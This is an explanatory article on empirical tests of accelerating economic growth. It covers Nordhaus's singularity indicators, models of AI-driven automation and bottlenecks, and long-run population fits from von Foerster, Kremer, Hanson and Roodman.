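# Empirical tests of accelerating economic growth

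## What accelerating growth means and what would count as a test

Economic growth is accelerating when its percentage rate keeps rising. The United States and Britain have not grown that way since the Second World War. Their output per worker has risen by a couple of per cent a year, and that rate has, if anything, fallen. According to some theories, technology, particularly artificial intelligence, will make the growth rate rise and keep rising. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) asked what should already be visible in economic statistics if growth is about to accelerate sharply. He released a revised version in 2017 and published the article in 2021, hoping that economists could keep track of whether the economy is stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating.

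Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean a sharp and lasting acceleration in economic growth driven by information technology. He dates it from the point where the economy grows by more than 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in under four years, compared with about 35 years at 2% growth.

The idea of accelerating growth starts from the falling cost of computing. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. That decline alone does not necessarily speed up growth in the whole economy, because people also need things computing can't provide, such as food, and making things also takes labour, energy and materials. Computing can become a million times cheaper while national output grows at only 2% a year. Any evidence of a general acceleration therefore has to come from economy-wide figures.

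### Four ways to grow

Suppose an economy produces 100 units and initially grows by 2 units a year. Its later output depends on the rule that growth follows.

| Rule | Output in year 25 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Growth rate in year 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 2 more units every year | 150 | 190 | 198 | 1.1% |
| Exponential: always 2% a year | 165 | 246 | 266 | 2% |
| Accelerating: the growth rate doubles every 25 years | 206 | 599 | 805 | 7% |
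| Hyperbolic: the growth rate rises in proportion to output | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% |

Hyperbolic growth is a special case of accelerating growth in which output reaches infinity at a finite date, here year 50. Output takes 25 years to double the first time, then 12.5, then 6.25, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. On the merely accelerating path, doubling times also shrink (about 24 years, then 14, then 10), but too slowly to add up to a finite total, so output is finite at every date.

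Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that most of this literature uses. A quantity A increases by kAʳ per unit of time, where k is a constant. An exponent r of 0 gives linear growth, 1 gives exponential growth, and anything above 1 gives hyperbolic growth (the last row of the table has r = 2). Under this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that this result comes from the choice of equation. If the increase is instead proportional to A times its own logarithm, A outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

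The two accelerating paths in the table would be hard to tell apart in data from year 25, when they stand at 206 and 200 and are both growing at 4%. They diverge later, with the hyperbolic path passing Nordhaus's 20% line in year 45 and the other in year 83. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish a singularity at a finite date from one that would take forever to arrive. He hardly needs that distinction for his purpose, since either would be a break with steady growth.

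The serious claim is that a hyperbola might fit better than an exponential over some long period of growth, not that output will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will, and treats the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity as a sign that some unmodelled limit must take over before then. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also rules out infinite output on physical grounds, but allows for a strong acceleration.

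### The quantities, and how they fit together

The definitions of productivity here follow *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because technology improves or because workers have more equipment or better skills. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth left over after subtracting the growth of measured inputs, chiefly capital and labour. This residual reflects better management and economies of scale as well as new technology.

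The subtraction rests on an identity that Robert Solow introduced in 1957:

growth of output = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The capital share is the rest. Using these shares as weights assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, under which each input earns the value of what it adds.

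Figures for US private nonfarm businesses in 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), illustrate the identity. Output grew 2.6%. Capital input grew 2.7%, and labour input, which accounts for skills as well as hours, grew 1.1%. With weights of roughly 0.38 and 0.62, the combined inputs grew 1.7%, so TFP grew 0.8%. Hours alone rose 0.4%, so output per hour rose 2.2%. Of that, TFP contributed 0.8 points, extra capital per hour 0.9 and a more skilled workforce 0.4. Some totals differ by a tenth of a point because of rounding.

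When an industry buys better computers, statisticians who adjust for quality count the improvement as more capital. TFP in that industry could therefore stay flat while output per hour rises, so both measures are worth tracking in any test of AI-driven acceleration.

The capital-output ratio is the stock of capital, such as buildings, machines and software, divided by a year's output. It can be measured in current dollars or in real terms, which adjust for changes in price and quality. Nordhaus's test uses the real ratio, which can rise while the current-dollar ratio stays the same. This happens, for example, if the price of computing power halves and firms keep holding the same dollar value of computers.

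The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the ratio of capital to labour responds to their relative price. If the cost of using a machine halves relative to wages and σ = 2, firms end up with four times as many machines per worker, and spending on machines doubles relative to the wage bill. With σ = 1, they use twice as many, and relative spending stays the same. With σ = 0.5, they use only 41% more, and relative spending falls by 29%. So an input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending if σ is above 1 and a shrinking share if σ is below 1. Much of Nordhaus's argument depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

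### Three mechanisms

The oldest proposed cause of acceleration is population. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In a 1993 study that Ord summarises, Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. This is the rule in the last row of the table.

Charles Jones's 1995 model makes acceleration harder to achieve. The flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers, L, and the existing level of technology, A, as L^λ × A^(1−β). The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β is above zero because easier ideas are found first. If the number of researchers is fixed, technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. Acceleration therefore depends on whether extra output keeps leading to more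 researchers.

Growth could also accelerate if machines replace labour. A firm can reinvest its profits in more machines, but it cannot build more workers, so the scarcity of workers holds growth back as long as production needs both. If machines can do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the standard models of growth through research generally become explosive once reinvestment can increase the stock of labour. These models already have increasing returns, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. The paper adds that explosive growth could emerge even without increasing returns. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that output growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year.

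The main objection is that bottlenecks could limit growth. If AI made half of all tasks, by cost, free, while the other half stayed as expensive as before and every product needed both in fixed proportions, output could at most double. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models with bottlenecks of this kind. Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded even where AI takes over the production of ideas, and Jones and Christopher Tonetti found a similar drag on growth when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

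Bottlenecks need not be permanent, though. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital and labour are complements at any given moment, but accumulating data makes machines better at one task after another until substitution dominates and output becomes unbounded in finite time. If something like that is right, finding σ below 1 today would not settle what σ will be later.

In the last mechanism, machines do the research. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successor. Recent models put this into Jones's equation by setting research labour equal to computing power times the efficiency of the AI software that runs on it. Efficiency then feeds back on itself, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With computing power held constant, growth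 is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, that is, if the gain from extra research labour outweighs the rate at which ideas get harder to find. For example, with invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is 0.9 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord adds a condition not visible in the equation, that the time each round of improvement takes must shrink towards zero for growth to reach a singularity at a finite date.

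*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a measurable condition for the research loop. The condition holds if a one-unit rise in model capability, on the paper's scale, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper also warns that algorithmic progress has so far depended on ever more computing power, and that a shortage of electricity or capital may limit its growth. Much of the evidence is internal to AI companies, and the paper lists measures they could feasibly publish.

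National statistics are poorly suited to detecting this loop early, because it could be well under way in a few laboratories before it showed up in any country's GDP. Nordhaus mainly tests for the substitution of information for labour, which he distinguishes from the research route.

### The steady pattern that acceleration would break

A test also needs a rival hypothesis, which here is steady growth. The classic statement of steady growth is a list that the economist Nicholas Kaldor drew up in 1961. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) reproduces and updates it. In their modern form, the facts are that the growth rates of output per worker and capital per worker have no trend, and neither do the return on capital, the capital-output ratio or capital's share of income. Kaldor called these "stylized facts", and his 1961 paper contained no systematic data.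 Economists still treat them as the least that a credible growth model must reproduce. The textbook model does so on a balanced growth path, along which every variable grows at a constant rate or stays constant.

Acceleration driven by machines would break several of these regularities, but the breaks would not be independent, because capital's share of income equals the return on capital times the capital-output ratio, with everything in current dollars. In the post-war American data of Herrendorf and colleagues, capital is worth about 2.89 times annual GDP and earns a gross return of about 11.1%. The product is about 32%, which is consistent with labour's share of about 68%. If capital's share rises, the return or the ratio must have risen too, so treating all three as separate confirmations would be double counting.

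Herrendorf and colleagues find that the facts broadly survive in both the United States and Britain, with some exceptions. Growth per worker has slowed rather than accelerated since the 1970s. Labour's share in the United States has fallen since 1990, as would be expected if machines were replacing workers. The capital-output ratio has risen in Britain, mainly because houses became more expensive, which has little to do with information technology.

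Jones and Romer (2009), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, included accelerating growth in a new list of six facts. In the passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they write that growth in both population and income per person sped up over thousands of years, from almost nothing to the rates of the last century. The steady growth in Kaldor's original list describes only a short, recent part of that history.

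### Under way, soon, or possible at all

People who argue for accelerating growth may be claiming that it is already under way, that it will come within a few decades, or only that it is possible. Twenty years of flat productivity growth would be direct evidence against an acceleration already under way, provided the statistics are sound. Rising productivity growth would be weaker evidence for one. Nordhaus calls it the most important implication of the theory but a poor differential diagnosis, since productivity can speed up for reasons unrelated to machines replacing people.

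Whether growth can accelerate depends on how far machines can replace people, how quickly ideas get harder to find and, ultimately, physics. Flat productivity has almost no bearing on it. Nordhaus is not very worried about physical limits. He roughly estimates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer, so output could grow without using more resources. Many of the models surveyed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allow very rapid growth if AI can replace human labour, but this does not show whether or when it will.

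The claim about the next few decades is the hardest to test, because a test depends on how early the theory predicts visible changes. On the hyperbolic path in the table, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% in the first ten years, even though it reaches infinity forty years later. American labour productivity growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is a larger change in one year than the hyperbolic path shows in its first decade. Other indicators might change earlier. In a model where machines gradually displace labour, capital's share of income should rise well before growth becomes extremely fast. If growth instead stays ordinary until AI crosses some threshold of ability, there may be very little evidence beforehand.

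## What the models predict for each economic indicator

The economy in Nordhaus's model makes one product, which people either consume or turn into new capital. All of that capital is information capital. K is the amount of it, and A is how much work each unit does, so production depends on the product AK, or effective capital. (A here is the efficiency of capital alone, not the general level of technology as in Jones's equation.) Nordhaus counts every other input, ordinary machinery included, as labour, L. Two equations describe the economy:

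Y = F(AK, L)

change in K per year = sY − δK

People save a constant fraction s of output Y, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Doubling both AK and L doubles output. If α is capital's share of income, h the growth rate of A and n the growth rate of labour, Solow's identity gives

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K) + (1 − α) × n

Effective capital grows faster than labour, so growth speeds up if α rises and slows down if α falls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether α rises or falls.

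If σ equals 1, α is constant, and capital and output eventually both grow at a rate of n + αh/(1 − α). For example, if capital earns a third of income, A improves by 10% a year and labour is constant, the economy grows at a fast but steady 5% a year for ever.

With σ below 1, the return on effective capital falls so quickly as it accumulates that capital's share of income shrinks towards zero. Output growth falls to the growth rate of labour, so output per worker stops rising. More effective capital alone can raise output only up to a limit, which is 50% above the starting level if σ is 0.5 and capital starts with a third of income.

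With σ above 1, capital's share climbs towards 100% and labour stops being a constraint. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK with c constant, so output per unit of capital is cA. The growth equation turns into

growth of Y = h − δ + scA

The last term contains A, which grows at rate h. At h = 10% that term doubles about every seven years, so the growth rate has no upper limit. Information capital produces output, output becomes more information capital, and each unit of capital does more work than it did the year before. Growth accelerates, but the path is not hyperbolic because output is still finite at every date.

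The result does not depend on assuming a constant saving rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a survey of this literature, shows that people with standard preferences would not cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Nordhaus found the outcome surprising, so he simulated it with constant labour, h = 10% and σ = 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income is near 80%. After about 70 years, it exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart. He adds that this would take much longer if effective capital grew more slowly.

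### Wages and shares from one formula

The standard production function with a constant σ is

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant a sets the weight of capital. Nordhaus's σ of 1.25 gives ρ = 0.2.

In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = (1 − a) × (Y/L)^(1 − ρ) = (1 − a) × (Y/L)^(1/σ)

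Wages therefore grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker. This ratio is 0.8 in the simulation, so when output per worker grows at 20% a year, wages grow at 16%. Labour's share of income falls toward zero, but workers still get rich because even slight complementarity with an enormous stock of machines makes them very productive. Stagnant wages would count against this model, although people often take them as a sign that machines are replacing workers.

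Multiplying the return on capital by K and dividing by Y gives capital's share:

α = a × (AK/Y)^ρ

This formula links two of Nordhaus's tests. Suppose capital's share rises from 0.33 to 0.40, a factor of 1.21. With ρ = 0.2, the quality-adjusted capital-output ratio AK/Y must have risen by a factor of 1.21 to the fifth power, or about 2.6. The implied rise depends heavily on σ, and would be 8.3-fold at σ = 1.1 but 1.5-fold at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is negative, so the same increase in capital's share requires the ratio to fall by 17.5%. A rising capital share with a flat quality-adjusted ratio does not fit the model at any σ above 1, and would suggest that something else had raised the share.

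The formula also explains why the simulation takes so long. The ratio of capital income to labour income grows at ρ times the growth rate of AK/L. If AK grows at 15% a year, the ratio grows at only 3% a year, and capital's share of income takes about ten years to rise from 33% to 40%.

Even that assumes a high starting growth rate, since an economy in which all capital improves by 10% a year and capital earns a third of income would already be growing at about 5%. Strictly, the model's α is the income share of information capital alone. If that share starts at 4%, information capital initially adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth, and with the same h and σ its share takes roughly a century to reach a third. The mechanism would operate throughout, but for decades it would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

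### Does the capital-output ratio rise or fall?

Nordhaus expects the real capital-output ratio to rise at an accelerating rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of regularly updated indicators that builds on his tests, omits this ratio. Trammell and his coauthors expect it to fall eventually, because each unit of capital would probably produce more and more output in an economy that grows by accumulating capital.

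The two predictions concern different quantities, and both are correct in Nordhaus's model. At the point in his simulation when output grows at 20% a year and capital's share is 80%, labour is constant, so effective capital must be growing at 20/0.8 = 25% a year. Ten percentage points of that come from better machines and 15 from more machines. Relative to output, effective capital is therefore rising by 5% a year, while the capital stock unadjusted for quality is falling by 5% a year.

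The quality-adjusted capital-output ratio, AK/Y, cannot rise forever, because capital's share of income cannot exceed 100%. If that share starts at 33%, AK/Y can rise to at most about 256 times its initial value. Once AK/Y is close to this ceiling, A keeps growing at 10% a year, so K/Y must fall by nearly 10% a year.

Simple accounting also shows, without any assumption about σ, that much faster growth lowers the unadjusted ratio unless people save far more than they do now. The ratio always equals s/(δ + growth of K). If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the ratio is 2.9 when capital grows at 2% and 0.8 when it grows at 20%. Keeping the ratio at 2.9 with 20% capital growth would require a saving rate of 71%.

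Timing also complicates the test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is widespread enough to raise output much. For example, a rush to build data centres could push the ratio up for some years before it falls.

Nordhaus's prediction that the quality-adjusted ratio will rise faster and faster is also less secure than his prediction that it will rise. If machines and output start out growing at the same rate, the ratio rises by 10% a year at first but by only 5% a year when growth reaches 20%. Nordhaus expects the rise to accelerate for a reason outside the simple model. Information capital makes up a growing share of the capital stock, so the average quality of capital improves faster over time.

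The model also implies a rising return on capital, because that return equals α × Y/K and both terms rise. But Nordhaus writes that the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero, which is hard to reconcile with his equations. In Trammell and Korinek, interest rates rise along with the efficiency of machines, and the Stanford tracker counts higher rates as a sign of transformation.

### Bottlenecks

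Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that bottlenecks come from whatever is essential and hard to improve. Consumers alone can create a bottleneck by spending a growing share of their income on things that don't get cheaper, in which case overall growth falls towards the productivity growth of those sectors. Nordhaus also considers the opposite case, in which spending shifts towards information products. Overall growth then rises, but only up to the growth rate of the information sector, so demand alone cannot produce the singularity he describes.

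Aghion and his co-authors divide production into many tasks, all of them necessary and hard to substitute for one another. Once a task can be automated, a machine can fully replace a person in it. Trammell and Korinek show that automation here has the same effect as making *labour* more efficient and capital less efficient. Each time the number of tasks that only people can do halves, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, while the existing machines are spread over more tasks.

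Aghion and colleagues asked whether AI is compatible with constant growth and a constant capital share. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the efficiency of labour grows at 2% a year. An economy could automate indefinitely and still resemble the American economy of the last century in both respects, so steady growth is not evidence that automation has stopped.

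The prediction for the capital share also becomes ambiguous. Extending machines to new tasks raises the share, but making machines better at tasks they already do lowers it when σ is below 1. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu have shown that the two effects can cancel, so that growth is balanced even though automation is far from complete. Information capital's share might likewise fail to rise if its prices fall faster than its quantity grows.

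Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to quantify these bottlenecks, which they call weak links, in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their formula for capital's share has the same form as the one above, but with σ below 1, so the share rises when the effective capital-output ratio falls. In their reading of American data, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

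Jones and Tonetti then let automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, growth rises for at least the next 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Income explodes only when the last weak links disappear. These dates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti label the draft preliminary and estimated which tasks machines took over in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

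In the slow case, ordinary fluctuations could hide the acceleration for half a century. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes more generally that growth speeds up substantially only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Cost can be a bottleneck too. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots that can do any job already exist, but nobody builds them because workers are cheaper. If capital earns a third of income, robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that replaces one worker. Until then the economy has a σ of exactly 1, constant income shares and steady growth. Past that point capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, growth accelerates and labour's share falls towards zero. Ordinary wage growth is enough to bring the economy to that point, even if robots never improve, and none of the indicators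 shows in advance that it is close.

### Wages that collapse or soar

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also start from tasks that complement one another, but they focus on what happens as machines come close to performing all of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task a person can. In their model, advances in computing let machines take on increasingly complex tasks, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation.

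Labour keeps its scarcity value as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each human-only task. If automation outpaces the supply of capital, displaced workers crowd into the remaining human-only tasks until some return to tasks that machines also do. From then on, wages only match the return on a machine doing the same work. This can happen well before full automation, even when tasks are strong complements. In one example, with ten units of capital per unit of labour and σ = 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks. Once machines do about 83%, wages start to fall steeply, dropping by roughly 85%.

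The speed of automation therefore has no simple relation to wages. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and tasks that never entirely run out, the long-run results are these:

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The simulations cover four scenarios. If automation continues at 1% a year, output grows at about 2% and wages grow almost as fast. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce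 again.

After full automation, growth in these simulations jumps to a steady 18% a year rather than continuing to accelerate, and stays just below Nordhaus's 20%. This rate follows from the assumptions that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, that 10% of capital wears out each year, and that people are only moderately patient.

The capital-output ratio barely changes. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, it starts at about 2.2 and ends at 2.0, while capital's share of income rises from about a third to nearly all. The rise in capital's share comes entirely from a higher return on capital. The ratio stays near its starting level only because people end up saving 56% of output. A test that looked for a large rise in the ratio would therefore miss even the complete automation of production.

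Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even if machines can do everything, provided society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When 10% of income goes to the owners of a fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow, business-as-usual pace of automation.

Trammell and Korinek find that a fixed resource also restrains growth, but less than one might expect. With constant technological progress and a resource share of 5%, automating production raises the steady growth rate from 1.5 to 20 times the rate of technological progress.

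Nordhaus's prediction of rising wages assumes that labour is uniform and an imperfect substitute for machines. He also considers what happens if machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers only. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise sharply. If machines replace skilled workers instead, everyone ends up doing unskilled work and wages become more equal. Data on average wages alone might not reveal either change in inequality.

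Wages may not rise even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers at a given moment. In *Data-Driven Automation*, growth is explosive but wages stagnate in the long run, because displacement eventually offsets what workers gain from higher productivity.

### When research comes first

Capital's share has to rise in Nordhaus's model because machines replace people in making goods. If AI instead replaces researchers while people still make everything else, growth could accelerate before capital's share changes at all. More ideas make each production worker more productive, so wages and output can rise together. Trammell and Korinek conclude that labour would probably keep a positive share of income in this case.

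Research is such a small part of the economy that it could expand enormously without changing national ratios much. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips in use has doubled about every ten months, yet spending on information-processing equipment is below 2% of American GDP.

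How long such an acceleration would last is much less certain. Using an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research alone would cause a temporary burst of growth, but raise the long-run rate only from a third to half of the population growth rate. Faster innovation can even reduce the incentive to innovate, since each new product earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. In one model by Aghion and his co-authors, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. But if research is easier to divide among machines than among people, growth could become hyperbolic while production still needs labour.

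A rapid burst of research could also bring forward the automation of production, so a steady capital share might not stay steady for long.

The predictions differ as follows. The column on full automation uses Korinek and Suh's version, without reserved jobs or scarce resources.

| Indicator | σ above 1 (Nordhaus's case) | Lasting bottlenecks | Production fully automated | Research automated first | Do the models disagree? |
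|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker | Rises without limit | Steady, or rises slowly | Jumps to a high, steady rate | Usually rises, perhaps only for a time | Yes, on size and duration |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Roughly steady | Rises towards 100% | Roughly steady at first | Yes |
| Real wages | Rise, but more slowly than output per worker | Rise | Collapse, then stagnate | Rise | Yes, on direction |
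| Capital-output ratio, quality-adjusted | Rises towards a ceiling | Steady; falls if capital's share rises | Little change | Depends on saving and on the quality of capital | Yes, on direction |
| Capital-output ratio, unadjusted | Eventually falls | Roughly steady | Little change, if saving rises enough | Falls, unless saving rises | Yes |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | May stall as prices fall | No clear prediction | Rises from a small base | Yes |
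| Return on capital | Rises | Roughly steady | Rises to a higher level | Rises if growth does | Mainly on size |
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 throughout | Below 1 | Below 1, then perfect substitution | Can stay below 1 in production | Yes |

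## Population and output over centuries

Estimates of world population go back thousands of years, much further than productivity statistics. They are also a rough guide to output before about 1800, because most people then lived close to subsistence and a bigger economy mainly meant more people. The longest tests of accelerating growth therefore begin with population estimates.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

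In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because animals compete for food and space. The three argued that people can communicate and work together, so a larger human population might be better at staying alive and grow faster. In their equation the growth rate of population, N, depends on a power of N itself:

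growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. This gave k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Because k is almost exactly 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic case with r = 2 in Ord's equation. World population is then roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

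According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that people would multiply to infinity. The paper's practical proposal was to halve the birth rate, so that the average family had slightly more than two children.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Von Foerster's curve (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
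| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Start of 2026 | about 8.3 | 205 |

Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) gives the years in which population reached each billion. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* gives the latest figure.

For about three decades after 1960, world population was higher than the curve predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) has it falling behind from around 1993. Actual and predicted population were so close in those years that this disagreement hardly matters.

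The population growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. On the curve, it keeps rising, passing 2.1% around 1980 and reaching about 3.5% in 1999. Population took 13 years to grow from four to five billion and 12 more to reach six billion, whereas the curve takes about nine years and then six. A comparison of population levels alone would have seemed to confirm the theory for roughly 25 years after the acceleration ended.

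The fit failed because people had fewer children, much as the paper had recommended. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports. The United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

The forecast was less precise than its date suggests, even before it failed. *End of the world in 2026?* fits newer data reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100. Johansen and Sornette found that many different curves fit the population figures about equally well, and they got 2078 when they let the date vary freely.

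To narrow this down, they added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, and extended the analysis to world output and share indices. The fits to population and economic data then gave the same date, 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The oscillations add adjustable parameters, and the hyperbola was fitted to population itself but to the logarithm of output, which implies far more explosive growth in output. They don't expect anything to become infinite, and interpret the singularity as a sign of an approaching change of regime, which may have begun when population growth peaked around 1970. Both continued acceleration and a slowdown fit the theory on this interpretation, so population data could hardly have refuted it.

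### Kremer's explanation

Kremer's 1993 study gave the hyperbola an economic basis. Its model, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes and extends, starts from a fixed amount of land. Output Y depends on technology A and population P:

Y = A × P^α

Here α is below 1, because each extra person has less land to work with. Income per person, Y/P, stays at a subsistence level, since families grow whenever it rises above that. If Y/P is constant, then

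growth of P = growth of A / (1 − α)

With α = 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, which everyone can then use. The growth rates of technology and population are therefore both proportional to population. If new ideas don't build on old ones, the population growth rate is proportional to P^(2/3) instead, and growth is still hyperbolic.

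To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and regressed the growth rate between successive dates on the population level, P. If the growth rate is proportional to P^B, exponential growth means B = 0 and von Foerster's curve means B is about 1. Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. This estimate is very far from zero, but much of it could come from the jump in growth around the industrial revolution, which rival theories also explain.

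Kremer's other test compares separate regions instead of following a single world total through time. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with room for the most people should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when regular contact between the hemispheres resumed. As predicted, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

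This is suggestive, but there are only five regions and they differed in more than size. Some had far more plants and animals suitable for farming. Roodman also cites Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's north–south orientation slowed the spread of innovations, an effect unrelated to the number of inventors. He considered testing his model separately on each continent, but judged the figures for the Americas before European contact too few and too uncertain.

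### Hanson's separate modes

History might instead consist of a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this pattern to estimates of world output going back two million years. Robin Hanson's preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Begins to dominate |
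|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

A new growth mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually outgrows the rest. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so the transition to farming was fairly sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the transition to industry so gradual that industry came to dominate only in 2020.

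Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model should fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three.

If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. A later version, Hanson (2000), suggests a doubling time of days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the change within about a century, with a doubling time of a month or less. These figures are based on two or three past transitions, one of which is the shift from the evolution of large-brained animals to human hunters.

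Recent growth also fits Hanson's model poorly. The model implies that the economy should be moving gradually towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, but by Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the smooth hyperbola but let chance events disturb it. Informally, his equation is

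growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is gross world product, s is a constant that reflects investment, and δ captures depreciation. A plague or an early invention changes Y, and with it all later growth. Kremer's regression left out this effect, by which shocks build up between one observation and the next.

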